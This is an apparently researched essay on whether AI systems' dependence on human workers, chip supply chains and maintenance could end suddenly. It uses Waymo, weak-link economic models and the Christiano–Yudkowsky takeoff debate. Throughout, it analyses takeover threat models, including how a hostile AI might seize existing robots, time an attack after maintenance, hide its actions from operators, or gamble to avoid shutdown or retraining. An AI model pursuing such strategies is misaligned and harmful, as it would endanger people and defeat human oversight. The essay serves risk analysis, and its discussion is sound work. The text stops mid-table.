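# Whether an AI's dependence on humans could end abruptly rather than gradually

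## What AI systems need people for, and why that might give warning

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips, electricity and machinery that people make and maintain. If all of those people stopped work, the systems would eventually stop too. Writers on AI risk disagree about how reassuring this is. Some argue that a hostile AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, could not eliminate humanity until machines had taken over the work that keeps the AI running, and that replacing so many workers would be slow and hard to miss. Others answer that the replacement could happen quickly, out of sight, or through machines that people had already built for other purposes.

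An AI population (all the running copies of one or more AI systems) depends on people if it would stop running, or stop growing, without their work. Every AI population today depends on people in both ways.

### The work behind a running model

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) traces the work that AI systems need people for, from specialised quartz mines to silicon wafers, then to the lithography machines that etch the wafers into chips, and finally to the buildings that hold the chips and the power sources that supply them. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and she published the piece in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

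Many firms in many countries share the middle of this chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists chip design, design software, manufacturing equipment, materials, fabrication, memory, packaging, server assembly, networking and cloud operation, and no country or company covers them all. American design and cloud firms rely on Asian fabrication, memory and assembly. The chip plants rely on foreign equipment and materials, and the equipment makers buy specialised parts from abroad. But *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that a single provider dominates the chips behind the most capable systems, and another dominates the fabrication of their transistors.

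Installed chips need constant attention as well. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) reports that a large data centre draws tens to hundreds of megawatts. It also needs cooling, water, optical links and a grid that can cope with its swings in demand. According to an article in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, few if any robots had the agility for jobs such as fixing overhead power lines and underground fibre cables, driving delivery trucks and replacing failing servers.

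Nobody has written down everything the chain needs, either. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation, Cotra and Lee consider what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies can profit by training AI on that knowledge, and that a generally capable AI could recover much of it by trial and error. She guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI population going, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and count them.

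A task is a weak link if the whole system needs it and only people can do it so far. In Lee's example, machines do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but a person must do the last 1%, so somebody has to be there. A system with even one such task left still depends on people, however much of the other work machines have taken over.

### Self-sufficiency and mere survival

Cotra proposed her milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, to replace "artificial general intelligence", a term she finds too vague to argue about. The population consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them. It is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly dropped dead. She thinks such a population will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

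The definition covers both capability, which is what an AI could do if it had the machines, and deployment, which is what people have actually given it to run. Cotra imagines an AI that could build and maintain power plants through robots, in a world where humans still do that work. If everyone died, the AI might not get robots built in time to save the grid it ran on, though she allows that it might find some creative way out. She expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short, because AI companies, chip plants and their equipment suppliers would race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

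Developers can copy a new model as soon as they finish it, but each robot has to be manufactured, a contrast that Denain and Rivière (2026) draw at the start of *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* If the robots needed to replace human workers have not been built, dependence on those workers can end only as fast as factories produce the robots. If the robots are already in place and lack only software that can operate them competently, a software update might be enough to end it.

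Staying switched on is also much easier than multiplying without limit. To stay on, the AIs would have to maintain power plants, buildings and chips, and replace what wore out. To multiply, they could begin by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware, but those gains would run out and they would then have to mine, manufacture and build. Cotra adds that, over the longer run, they would have to find new materials when the old ones grew scarce, adapt to heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

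Unattended endurance is how long an AI population would keep running if all human work stopped today. Neither three weeks nor ten years would amount to self-sufficiency, but a hostile AI would be in a very different position with ten years, because it could use that time to learn the work it still needed people to do.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide for the AI

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made a reassuring argument in a blog post that also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI). The post discusses a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

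In one post, AI Impacts assumes for the sake of argument that an AI kills everyone, and considers what would happen next. Power plants would have no operators, and nobody would make new parts when the old ones failed. The AI's chips, which the post estimates would last five to seven years, would wear out with no industry left to replace them. In anything like present conditions, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself.

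An AI might be able to learn to do all of this work itself, but it could not be confident of its skills without trying them out. If it killed its maintenance staff before doing so, it would be risking its whole future, so an AI that cared about its future would want to test its skills first. Dexterous robots would lower the risk without removing it, since most humans have good hands and still find particular crafts hard to learn.

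The warning is supposed to come from those tests. It is very hard to establish whether a superintelligent AI is deceiving people about its motives, but much easier to find out whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. People might even request the test themselves, for instance by asking an AI to design von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find), a request that AI Impacts considers obviously dangerous. Enslaving or persuading the skilled workers would be a poor way around the difficulty, because the AI would need all of the relevant people, in many countries, whereas an ordinary conspiracy can pick a few.

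The reasoning applies only to an AI with long-term goals, as AI Impacts concedes. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power, but it might still destroy people and itself, as some humans do in murder-suicides. Dependence on people also gives no protection if the AI fails to notice it. One LessWrong reply describes a less calculating system that plays the part of a villainous AI, gets control of a large share of the world's computing and power, does terrible damage, and discovers only later that nobody is left to maintain it.

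Even a calculating AI's tests might go undetected, because they might not look like tests. If chip makers put AI in charge of their plants because it is profitable, as Cotra expects, the AI would acquire and prove its skills through ordinary work, with the companies' encouragement. Outsiders could see all of this and have no reason to think it was preparation. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it may also be more willing to gamble, since waiting would be risky too.

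A commenter on the AI Impacts post accepts that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to stay hospitable to humans for more than zero days, but thinks the interesting question is how many more. The commenter argues that the post does little to answer this because it doesn't try to approach the problem as an AI trying to solve it would, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations" and overstates the obstacles.

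The comment doesn't list these mitigations, but another reply on LessWrong offers several. The AI might find a much simpler way to manufacture its hardware. Robots might be easier than people think once a superintelligence organised them. Enough automated industry might be left to give the AI years to learn to make repairs. According to the same reply, the cheapest and quickest path to independence would probably involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations, so suddenly wiping out humanity would be a bad plan for the AI even if the mitigations worked.

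### Three ways round the obstacle

The pessimist objection builds on partial fixes of this kind. A hostile AI does not need to create a second industrial civilisation in public before it moves against the existing one, because it has at least three other routes.

An AI could seize machines that people have already built. Luisa Rodriguez, presenting her interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes superintelligences in a data centre steering today's best robots as they weld, screw and build. She describes unskilled workers coached by phone as a possible intermediate step, and says people would have strong economic and military reasons to set up such a system. A hostile AI would then only have to take control of the robots.

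An AI might also survive on existing hardware. A world that had lost its people would still contain solar panels, power stations and warehouses of unused chips. The AI could therefore act before it was self-sufficient, as long as it could keep running without human upkeep for longer than it needed to build machines to take over every task that still depended on people.

The remaining route is a leap in manufacturing technology that would make the present chain unnecessary. Cotra suggests that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. In a conversation with Lee, she thought it plausible that AIs directing laboratory research could develop something like this before robots took over the existing factories. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably figure something out, but that the work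 could plausibly take decades.

The best reply to the objection is that physical industry is conspicuous. In the comments under the Understanding AI article, its author supposes that an AI has a trillion dollars and the mental capacity of a million workers, and wants an army of robots. A large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Recruits with the right skills will work out what they are building, and some will tell the government. An AI building on an uninhabited island would first need a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could stockpile small arms, but a global war also takes heavy equipment.

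This argument is persuasive about new construction. It is weaker for machines already in service, whose owners obtained their permits years ago. How well it applies to a laboratory technology depends on how much building that technology would need.

### What "abrupt" can mean

Arguments about an abrupt end to dependence often mix three claims. Dependence might end within weeks or months. It might end without any earlier sign that outsiders could recognise. Or it might end after signs that people saw but could not act on in time.

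How long AI systems would take to stop needing people depends on how much usable machinery exists at the start and on the robot doubling time, which is how long an automated industry would take to double its stock of robots and other machines. Even a fast change could happen in full public view. AI's last remaining need for people could also end on a particular day even under a continuous takeoff, in which each AI system is only somewhat better than the one before.

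A slow change could go unnoticed. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are everywhere, people still perform scattered tasks, and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she calls the point at which machines can first produce anything at all in a sector without human help "adequacy". She doubts it will be easy to tell when AI research reaches that point, because no one would bother to hand the research over to AIs that could barely do it. Much the same should be true of a chip plant, since its managers are unlikely to send the staff home to test whether machines can run it alone.

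People can intervene successfully only if the warning time is longer than the response time. Warning time runs from the first sign outsiders could recognise to the end of the AI's dependence on people. Response time is how long people need to notice such a sign, agree on what it means and act. Six months of warning may therefore be enough in some situations, while five years may be too little if people respond slowly.

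Automation can reduce the warning people get and also increase the time they need to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations in finance, logistics or medicine that keep the legal authority and physical access to switch an AI off, but find this increasingly difficult because they have no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know the job and rehearsed transitions would make switching it off less disruptive, but they cost money to maintain even in years when nothing goes wrong.

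### Power before independence

AIs could become dangerous before they stop depending on people. Cotra thinks it plausible that they could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. She and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people at a reasonable cost, although he believes it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would not put up with it. Cotra thinks the number matters a good deal, because once an AI population needs only thousands of people, or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough to sustain it.

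An AI's dependence on people does obstruct human extinction. Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and two colleagues examined whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they concluded it could succeed only if it had all four of the following: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without human support.

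An AI that lacked only the ability to operate without people could wait. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that humanity would probably not regain control once it had lost it, so the AI would have no reason to hurry. In the meantime, people could go on working the mines and power stations and building the machines that would replace them. Any warning that the AI's dependence was about to end would then come after people had lost the means to act on it.

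## Driverless taxis: how the last human task keeps a system dependent

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs thousands of taxis without drivers. Many people still work on those taxis, and the service would stop without them. Waymo is a small real-world example of machines taking over most of a job while still depending on people.

### Removing the driver

The human driver was hard to remove from taxis. In a discussion with Cotra about self-sufficient AI, Lee recalled that about ten years earlier, Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly. It turned out to be very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, though people had thought they could extrapolate.

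A calculation with made-up numbers shows why 99% was far from good enough. Suppose a ride contains 20 situations that could go wrong, and the software handles each correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 82% of rides would finish without a mistake. At 99.99%, about 99.8% would.

Sources disagree about when driverless rides began in Phoenix. PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026) gives 2018, while Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* dates "true driverless rides" to 2020, probably because most of the early cars had safety drivers. Growth was slow for several years and then very fast. Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later, according to *Waymo*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling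 Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026.

Waymo's fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The main limit on growth may now be the supply of cars, which Understanding Robots' *How Waymo plans to grow its fleet and stay ahead of Tesla* calls Waymo's biggest obstacle. The article puts the rumoured cost of the older cars at around $150,000 each. Part of that cost came from having a contractor take finished Jaguars apart to add the sensors.

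Outsiders could follow most of this as it happened. In Atlanta and Dallas, state regulators oversaw 14 to 15 months of testing before the driverless service began. Waymo has been testing in Philadelphia since July 2025 and is still not allowed to run its cars there without a safety driver. But even automation this public can be hard for bystanders to check. In September 2026 a woman in Philadelphia photographed a Waymo that seemed to have nobody at the wheel. According to PhillyVoice, the state transport department told Waymo to investigate, which left the company to check itself. Waymo reviewed about two dozen instances of its cars driving near the intersection where she took the photo and reported that every car had a driver.

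### The people who still keep the cars running

Some of the remaining staff help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. The total number employed must be larger, because they work in shifts. The assistants do not drive. When a car needs information, it sends a request, and the driving software can use or reject the assistant's advice. Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026) reports that assistants work in the Philippines, Michigan and Arizona, and that Waymo's chief safety officer compared the arrangement to phoning a friend.

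Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week at the time. Even if all 70 assistants had been busy every minute of the week, each ride would have received less than two minutes of human attention on average. But the cars still need human help. As the service spreads, they keep meeting situations they have no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, expects Washington's motorcades, protests and road closures to cause many more. In San Francisco, police or firefighters occasionally have to deal with a stuck car.

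The depots need many more people, about 70 at each one according to Jalopnik. Handlers make sure the cars are in the right spot and charging, collect their data and fix technical problems, while other workers clean up after passengers. One car came back with two pig heads in the back seat. The account draws on Reist's (2026) interview with a Bay Area handler in *Cleaning Up Poop*. The handler worked for a contractor, and the job paid $29 an hour after a week of training.

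If all of these people stopped work today, the cars would probably run out of charge within a day or so, however well they drove. Removing the driver has greatly reduced the human work in each ride, but the fleet can still run for only a very short time without people.

This dependence is also hard to judge from outside. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* points out that, until February 2026, Waymo kept confidential such numbers as how often its cars request help. Passengers riding with an empty front seat couldn't tell how much help the car was getting.

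### The last 1%

Lee expects much of industry to follow a similar path. For most tasks, he argues, companies can already buy a specialised robot that does 90% of the work and is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. They still need somebody to bring it a box of parts. He expects them to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and expand the whole system. Machines and people would remain complements for a long time, each making the other more useful.

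This is a good reason to distrust high automation percentages. As at Lee's mine in Chile, output per worker can rise enormously while the operation still stops if the last workers leave.

But Lee's argument is largely about what is profitable for companies. A company might keep a person to carry boxes because the person is cheaper than a humanoid robot, even if the robot could do the job. The difference in cost would matter little to a hostile AI trying to survive without people. If the last 1% stays human only because human labour is cheap, dependence could end as soon as somebody puts enough existing robots to work. If no robot can do the work, the AI would have to wait for better robots.

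Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether the last tasks would be automated one at a time. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of them together, as happened with mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic, chess and some kinds of search separately, with methods specific to each. Coding, conversation, essay writing and answering history questions then arrived "all in a mush around the same time", because developers trained models on a very broad range of material. She thinks physical work is on the same path. Factory machines do narrow jobs, while self-driving cars handle a much wider range of events but can still only drive. Mining, building power plants, repairing robots and dealing with surprises would require even more general machines.

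Waymo's record partly supports both Lee and Cotra. Waymo took years to get from software that usually worked to software that could replace the driver, which is Lee's point. But the driver handled thousands of different situations, and Waymo replaced the driver with one system instead of automating each situation separately. If Cotra is right about robots, the last human tasks could disappear sooner than Lee expects, and many could disappear at once.

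### What the economics of weak links predicts

Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades. They use "weak link" more broadly than the sense so far, for any essential task that holds back the rest, whether a person or a machine performs it. The best-known model is Michael Kremer's O-ring production function of 1993. The name comes from the gasket whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, as *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains. In its simplest form, the model gives each task a quality between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

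output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If one task has a quality of zero, output is zero, however good the others are. With 100 tasks, each at a quality of 0.99, output is about 37% of what perfect work would produce. Improving one task also makes improvements to the others more valuable. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), applies this to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the people who perform the remaining steps become more valuable.

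A second family of models allows tasks to substitute for each other, but poorly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the relationship as:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of individual tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If σ is 0.5 and there are only two tasks, each with an output of 1, total output is 0.5. Increasing the output of one task without limit raises the total toward 1 but never above it.

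The gains in output can be surprisingly small. Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with σ at their baseline value of 0.3, infinite productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. Infinite productivity in 95% of all tasks would multiply it by about 3.6. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at the other 5%.

Their paper builds on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In that model, machines and people have a fixed productivity at each task, and automation advances at a pace the modellers set. Bottlenecks may restrain growth, but it can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti let machines improve faster than people, and let firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. They also assume that extra output pays for research,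 which improves the machines and leads to more automation.

They simulate this process in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Simulated incomes then become infinite before 2060, once the last weak links are gone, unless some essential tasks always need people.

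The paper compares a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. In the private-business simulation, economic growth looks the same in both for the next 75 years, so people couldn't tell from growth figures alone which future they were in.

These numbers are fragile. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the authors asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in the past, a method they call a "heroic measurement". For private business, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

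Some critics reject the slow timetable. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI researchers differ so much largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints on growth. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

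The disagreement is mostly about when the last weak links will be automated, not about what the equations imply for a world without people. In Jones and Tonetti's production function, if human labour drops to zero while even a small share of tasks still needs it, total output is zero. Once machines can do every task, output without people is whatever the machines can make. Jones and Tonetti do not discuss human extinction, and their model is not meant for it, but in the model the dependence on people ends very abruptly when the last task is automated.

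### Smooth improvement, sudden adoption

Automation can also happen in jumps before it reaches the last task. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) start from Kremer's assumption that task qualities multiply, and add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better, so automating one task changes the value of automating the next. They find that firms may have to adopt several machines together, even if the machines improve gradually.

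In an invented example of how this could happen, a worker has one day to divide among three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day it gets. Output is the three qualities multiplied together. Working alone, the worker gives each task a third of the day, for an output of 1/27, or about 0.04. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.5, and costs as much as 0.1 units of output.

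With one machine, the worker splits the day between two tasks and output rises to 0.125, a gain of about 0.09, which is less than the machine costs. With two machines, the worker spends the whole day on the remaining task and output rises to 0.25, a gain of about 0.21. That is slightly more than the two machines cost, so the firm buys both. If the machines' quality were 0.48, two of them wouldn't pay for themselves either and the firm would buy none, so a tiny improvement in quality takes the firm from no machines to two.

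The worker remains essential in this example, and Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that the usual indices of automation exposure, which add up risk task by task, overstate how many people machines will displace. Those indices would also be a poor guide to when an AI population will stop needing people, since they give little information about which tasks the others depend on.

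### How endurance can jump

Economic models usually treat production as continuous, but many human tasks are needed only occasionally. A power plant might need an operator every day and a major overhaul every few years. If everyone disappeared, the plant would keep running until it first needed a task that machines could not do.

An imaginary AI population depends on four human tasks, which fall due daily, monthly, yearly and every ten years. Each task employs 250 people, and the system fails if anyone misses a task. The system can therefore run without people only for the shortest interval among the tasks they still do. In this example, machines take over the daily task first, then the yearly one, then the monthly one, and finally the ten-yearly one.

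| Tasks people still do | People needed | Endurance |
|---|---:|---|
| Daily, monthly, yearly, ten-yearly | 1,000 | One day |
| Monthly, yearly, ten-yearly | 750 | One month |
| Monthly, ten-yearly | 500 | One month |
| Ten-yearly | 250 | Ten years |
| None | 0 | No fixed limit |

The number of workers falls by 250 at every step. Automating the yearly task leaves endurance unchanged at one month, because the system would still stop once the monthly task went undone. Automating the monthly task then raises endurance to ten years, 120 times as long.

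These figures are maximums. If people disappeared halfway through a month, the AI would have about two weeks left before the monthly task came due. A hostile AI that could choose its timing would do better to act just after the maintenance crew had finished.

Weak links delay the end of dependence, since one frequent task can keep a highly automated system from running alone for long. They can also make the end abrupt, because once that task no longer needs a human, the earlier automation lets the system run alone for much longer. Someone who tracked employment would see a steady decline and nothing unusual about the step from 500 workers to 250. To see why that step mattered, they would need to know which tasks remained, how often each had to be done and whether a machine could do it. Waymo's long silence about its remote assistants suggests that companies may not volunteer this information.

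The remaining human task also affects whether people have time to act. While the monthly task needs people, they can stop the system within a month by refusing to do it, provided that they realise they should and can agree to. Once machines do that task, a refusal to work would have no effect for up to ten years. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may also speed up the risks from AI even as they slow the benefits, because damage to one link can cause great harm. His example is a bad actor who uses a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

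### Would many weak links fall one by one?

This example has only four tasks, but a real AI population would depend on humans for thousands, from repairing power lines to knowing the right settings for a machine in a chip plant. One might expect so many dependencies to disappear gradually, so that endurance would rise in small steps with no large jump at the end.

How suddenly the system's endurance without humans rises depends on the order in which machines take over the human tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 needed daily, 25 monthly, 25 yearly and 25 every ten years. If machines take over all the daily tasks first, then the monthly, yearly and ten-yearly ones, endurance rises after the 25th, 50th and 75th tasks. With a wider mix of intervals, it would rise almost smoothly. But if machines take over the tasks in random order, the last daily task is, on average, about the 97th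 to be taken over, so endurance stays at one day for nearly the whole process and then rises very quickly. In that case, having more human tasks makes the rise more sudden.

Automation may follow something closer to the orderly version, because companies usually save more by automating tasks that people perform constantly, which tend to take up more labour. Waymo started with driving, which needed a person's attention throughout every trip. But its depot workers still charge and clean cars every day. Difficulty and wages also affect which tasks companies automate, and one daily task that still needs people is enough to keep the system from running for long without them.

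Studies of how automation spreads do not settle whether dependence would end abruptly or gradually. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data improves machines at the tasks they already do and helps them take on new ones. Even when the economy is heading for full automation, the share of tasks that people perform shrinks more and more slowly, which favours a gradual end. But a small share of tasks can still include one that must be done every day, so the share could decline slowly for decades while endurance hardly changed.

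*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that the steps AI carries out in a job tend to occur in unbroken chains, and that jobs use less AI when the steps suited to it are scattered. A human step may therefore discourage automation on both sides of it. If a machine later takes over that step, the ones next to it may become worth automating too. It is less clear whether mines and power stations would behave the same way, but the finding gives some reason to expect the remaining human tasks to be automated in groups. Cotra's general-purpose robots would have a similar effect on a larger scale.

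The more serious problem is that the example assumes one missed task stops everything. Real systems have spare parts, duplicate equipment and some tolerance for neglect. If Waymo's depot staff walked out, the cars would go out of service over several hours as each one ran low on charge. A large AI population might likewise lose some of its data centres first and carry on at a reduced size. This would make the jump in how long it could last without humans less abrupt, because that time would depend on how much of the population had to survive.

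Dependence can also end sooner when there are duplicate sites. Suppose ten mines produce the same metal, and nine still need people. If the tenth can run by itself and supply enough for a smaller AI population, that population does not need the other nine. It needs only one complete set of mines, factories and power plants that can run without people. An industry's average level of automation could therefore look reassuringly low when the first such set is ready.

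## Whether smooth AI progress means a smooth loss of dependence

People who expect plenty of warning often reason that each new AI system is usually only somewhat better than the last, so machines will take over human work gradually and visibly. This reasoning grew out of a long dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The best-known opponents in that dispute are Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky, whose scenario of everyone dropping dead within the same second came up earlier.

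### The dispute over takeoff

Christiano forecast a slow takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Under his test, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the normal 3% to 4%.

"Slow" is a confusing name for this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, while Christiano meant a few years. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that the word here means smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than a sudden one.

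Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already be changing the economy and the balance of military power. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky answered that a small difference in design can make an enormous difference in effect. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but nowhere near 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise steadily.

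Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, because he thinks laws and bureaucracy will keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. He argues that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. He also thinks the fatal system could be an odd prototype that few people had invested in, just as the Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of transport spending. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

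### How the forecasts have fared

Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve in small steps. In the 2021 debate, he thought OpenAI's Codex, an early example, was not yet useful. Coding assistants have since improved through a long series of versions, and many programmers now use them every day. This record fits Christiano's forecast better, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years.

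Christiano also predicted investment better than Yudkowsky did. He expected spending on AI to climb rapidly, eventually into the trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" under his own model. Large technology companies have since sharply increased their spending on AI. Yudkowsky later allowed that such a surge in investment could happen, but thought it could still end in sudden disaster.

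They also disagreed about AI research. Christiano expected AI to automate it gradually, while Yudkowsky thought AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI companies are already trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. That looks like the start of the intermediate stage Christiano predicted, but it is little evidence of how long the stage will last.

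The test remains open. World output has come nowhere near growing 19% a year. Yudkowsky expected this, but Christiano's forecast allows for that growth to come later. On how AI improves, the record so far favours Christiano. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies generally, where such jumps are very rare, although it treats the question as open.

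### What the inference needs

Even if AI keeps improving smoothly, its dependence on people would end gradually and visibly only if several other conditions held, and any of them could fail. The range of work that machines can do without people would also have to grow smoothly. Companies would have to put new abilities to use about as fast as they appeared. The process would have to take longer than people need to respond. And the people watching would have to understand what they were seeing and object to it.

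### Crossing a threshold

Yudkowsky compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of these that go on to split another atom. If two nearly identical reactors each start with 1,000 neutrons, the one with a factor of 0.999 will almost certainly have none left after 10,000 rounds, while the one with a factor of 1.001 will have about 22 million.

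Self-sufficiency has a similar threshold. An AI population that builds 99 machines for every 100 that wear out slowly dies out, while one that builds 101 survives. But a round of neutrons takes a tiny fraction of a second and a generation of machines might take years, so a population just past the threshold would grow much more slowly than a chain reaction. It would no longer need people, but no dramatic event would make that obvious to them.

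An AI's behaviour could change more suddenly than its abilities. Yudkowsky imagines a system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators, and a slightly better one, perhaps only hours later, that can hide everything. The weaker system would do nothing suspicious because it would expect its operators to catch it, while the stronger one would act. How long an AI could last without people could matter in the same way. In the earlier four-task example, a hostile AI that could last one month would have good reason to wait, while one that could last ten years might not.

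Christiano expects that by the time people leave a process completely, they will be adding only a little to its output, so their departure won't remove a weak link that was severely limiting output. Yudkowsky thinks this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how computers overtook people at Go.

If Christiano is right, output would not jump when the last workers left. But machines would already have been able to manage without them for some time, so dependence would have ended while people were still working and seemed to be needed. If the workers instead did an essential task until the day a machine took it over, dependence would end abruptly that day, which may be easier to notice than the smoother change.

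### Capability waiting for deployment

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky suggested that the company whose AI ended the world could also have built a true self-driving car, but regulators would have approved it a few years too late. Christiano answered that self-driving cars would probably be in wide use by then, and that the real question was whether companies could deploy technical improvements to them.

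Any machine that runs on software can improve abruptly when it is updated, even if developers improved the software gradually. Suppose a million robots can each do 60% of a maintenance worker's tasks. Over two years, developers improve the software in small steps until the same robots could do 95%, but their company waits until the end to release it. The robots in service then go from 60% to 95% overnight. Christiano accepts that the size of such jumps depends on arbitrary decisions about when to release something.

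He also concedes that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. The same could happen with physical work. A safety rule or labour agreement might keep capable software out of mines and power stations for years while the software kept improving. If the restriction were then lifted, the software might take over many human tasks at once.

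In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a reason to expect the final deployment to be fast even without such a restriction. If the necessary abilities take several more years to arrive, she expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the chip and data-centre industry by then, which would make it quick to deploy the newest generation there. Early automation would therefore make the change more gradual overall, but could speed up the last part.

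A software update cannot give a robot arms that it lacks, of course, or supply a spare part that nobody has made.

### Smooth growth can be fast

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI and people can do the same work, so total output is the sum of what each produces. AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant, the figures are as follows.

| Years before or after AI matches human output | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output over the previous year |
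|---|---:|---:|
| 4 before | 1% | – |
| 3 before | 4% | 2% |
| 2 before | 11% | 7% |
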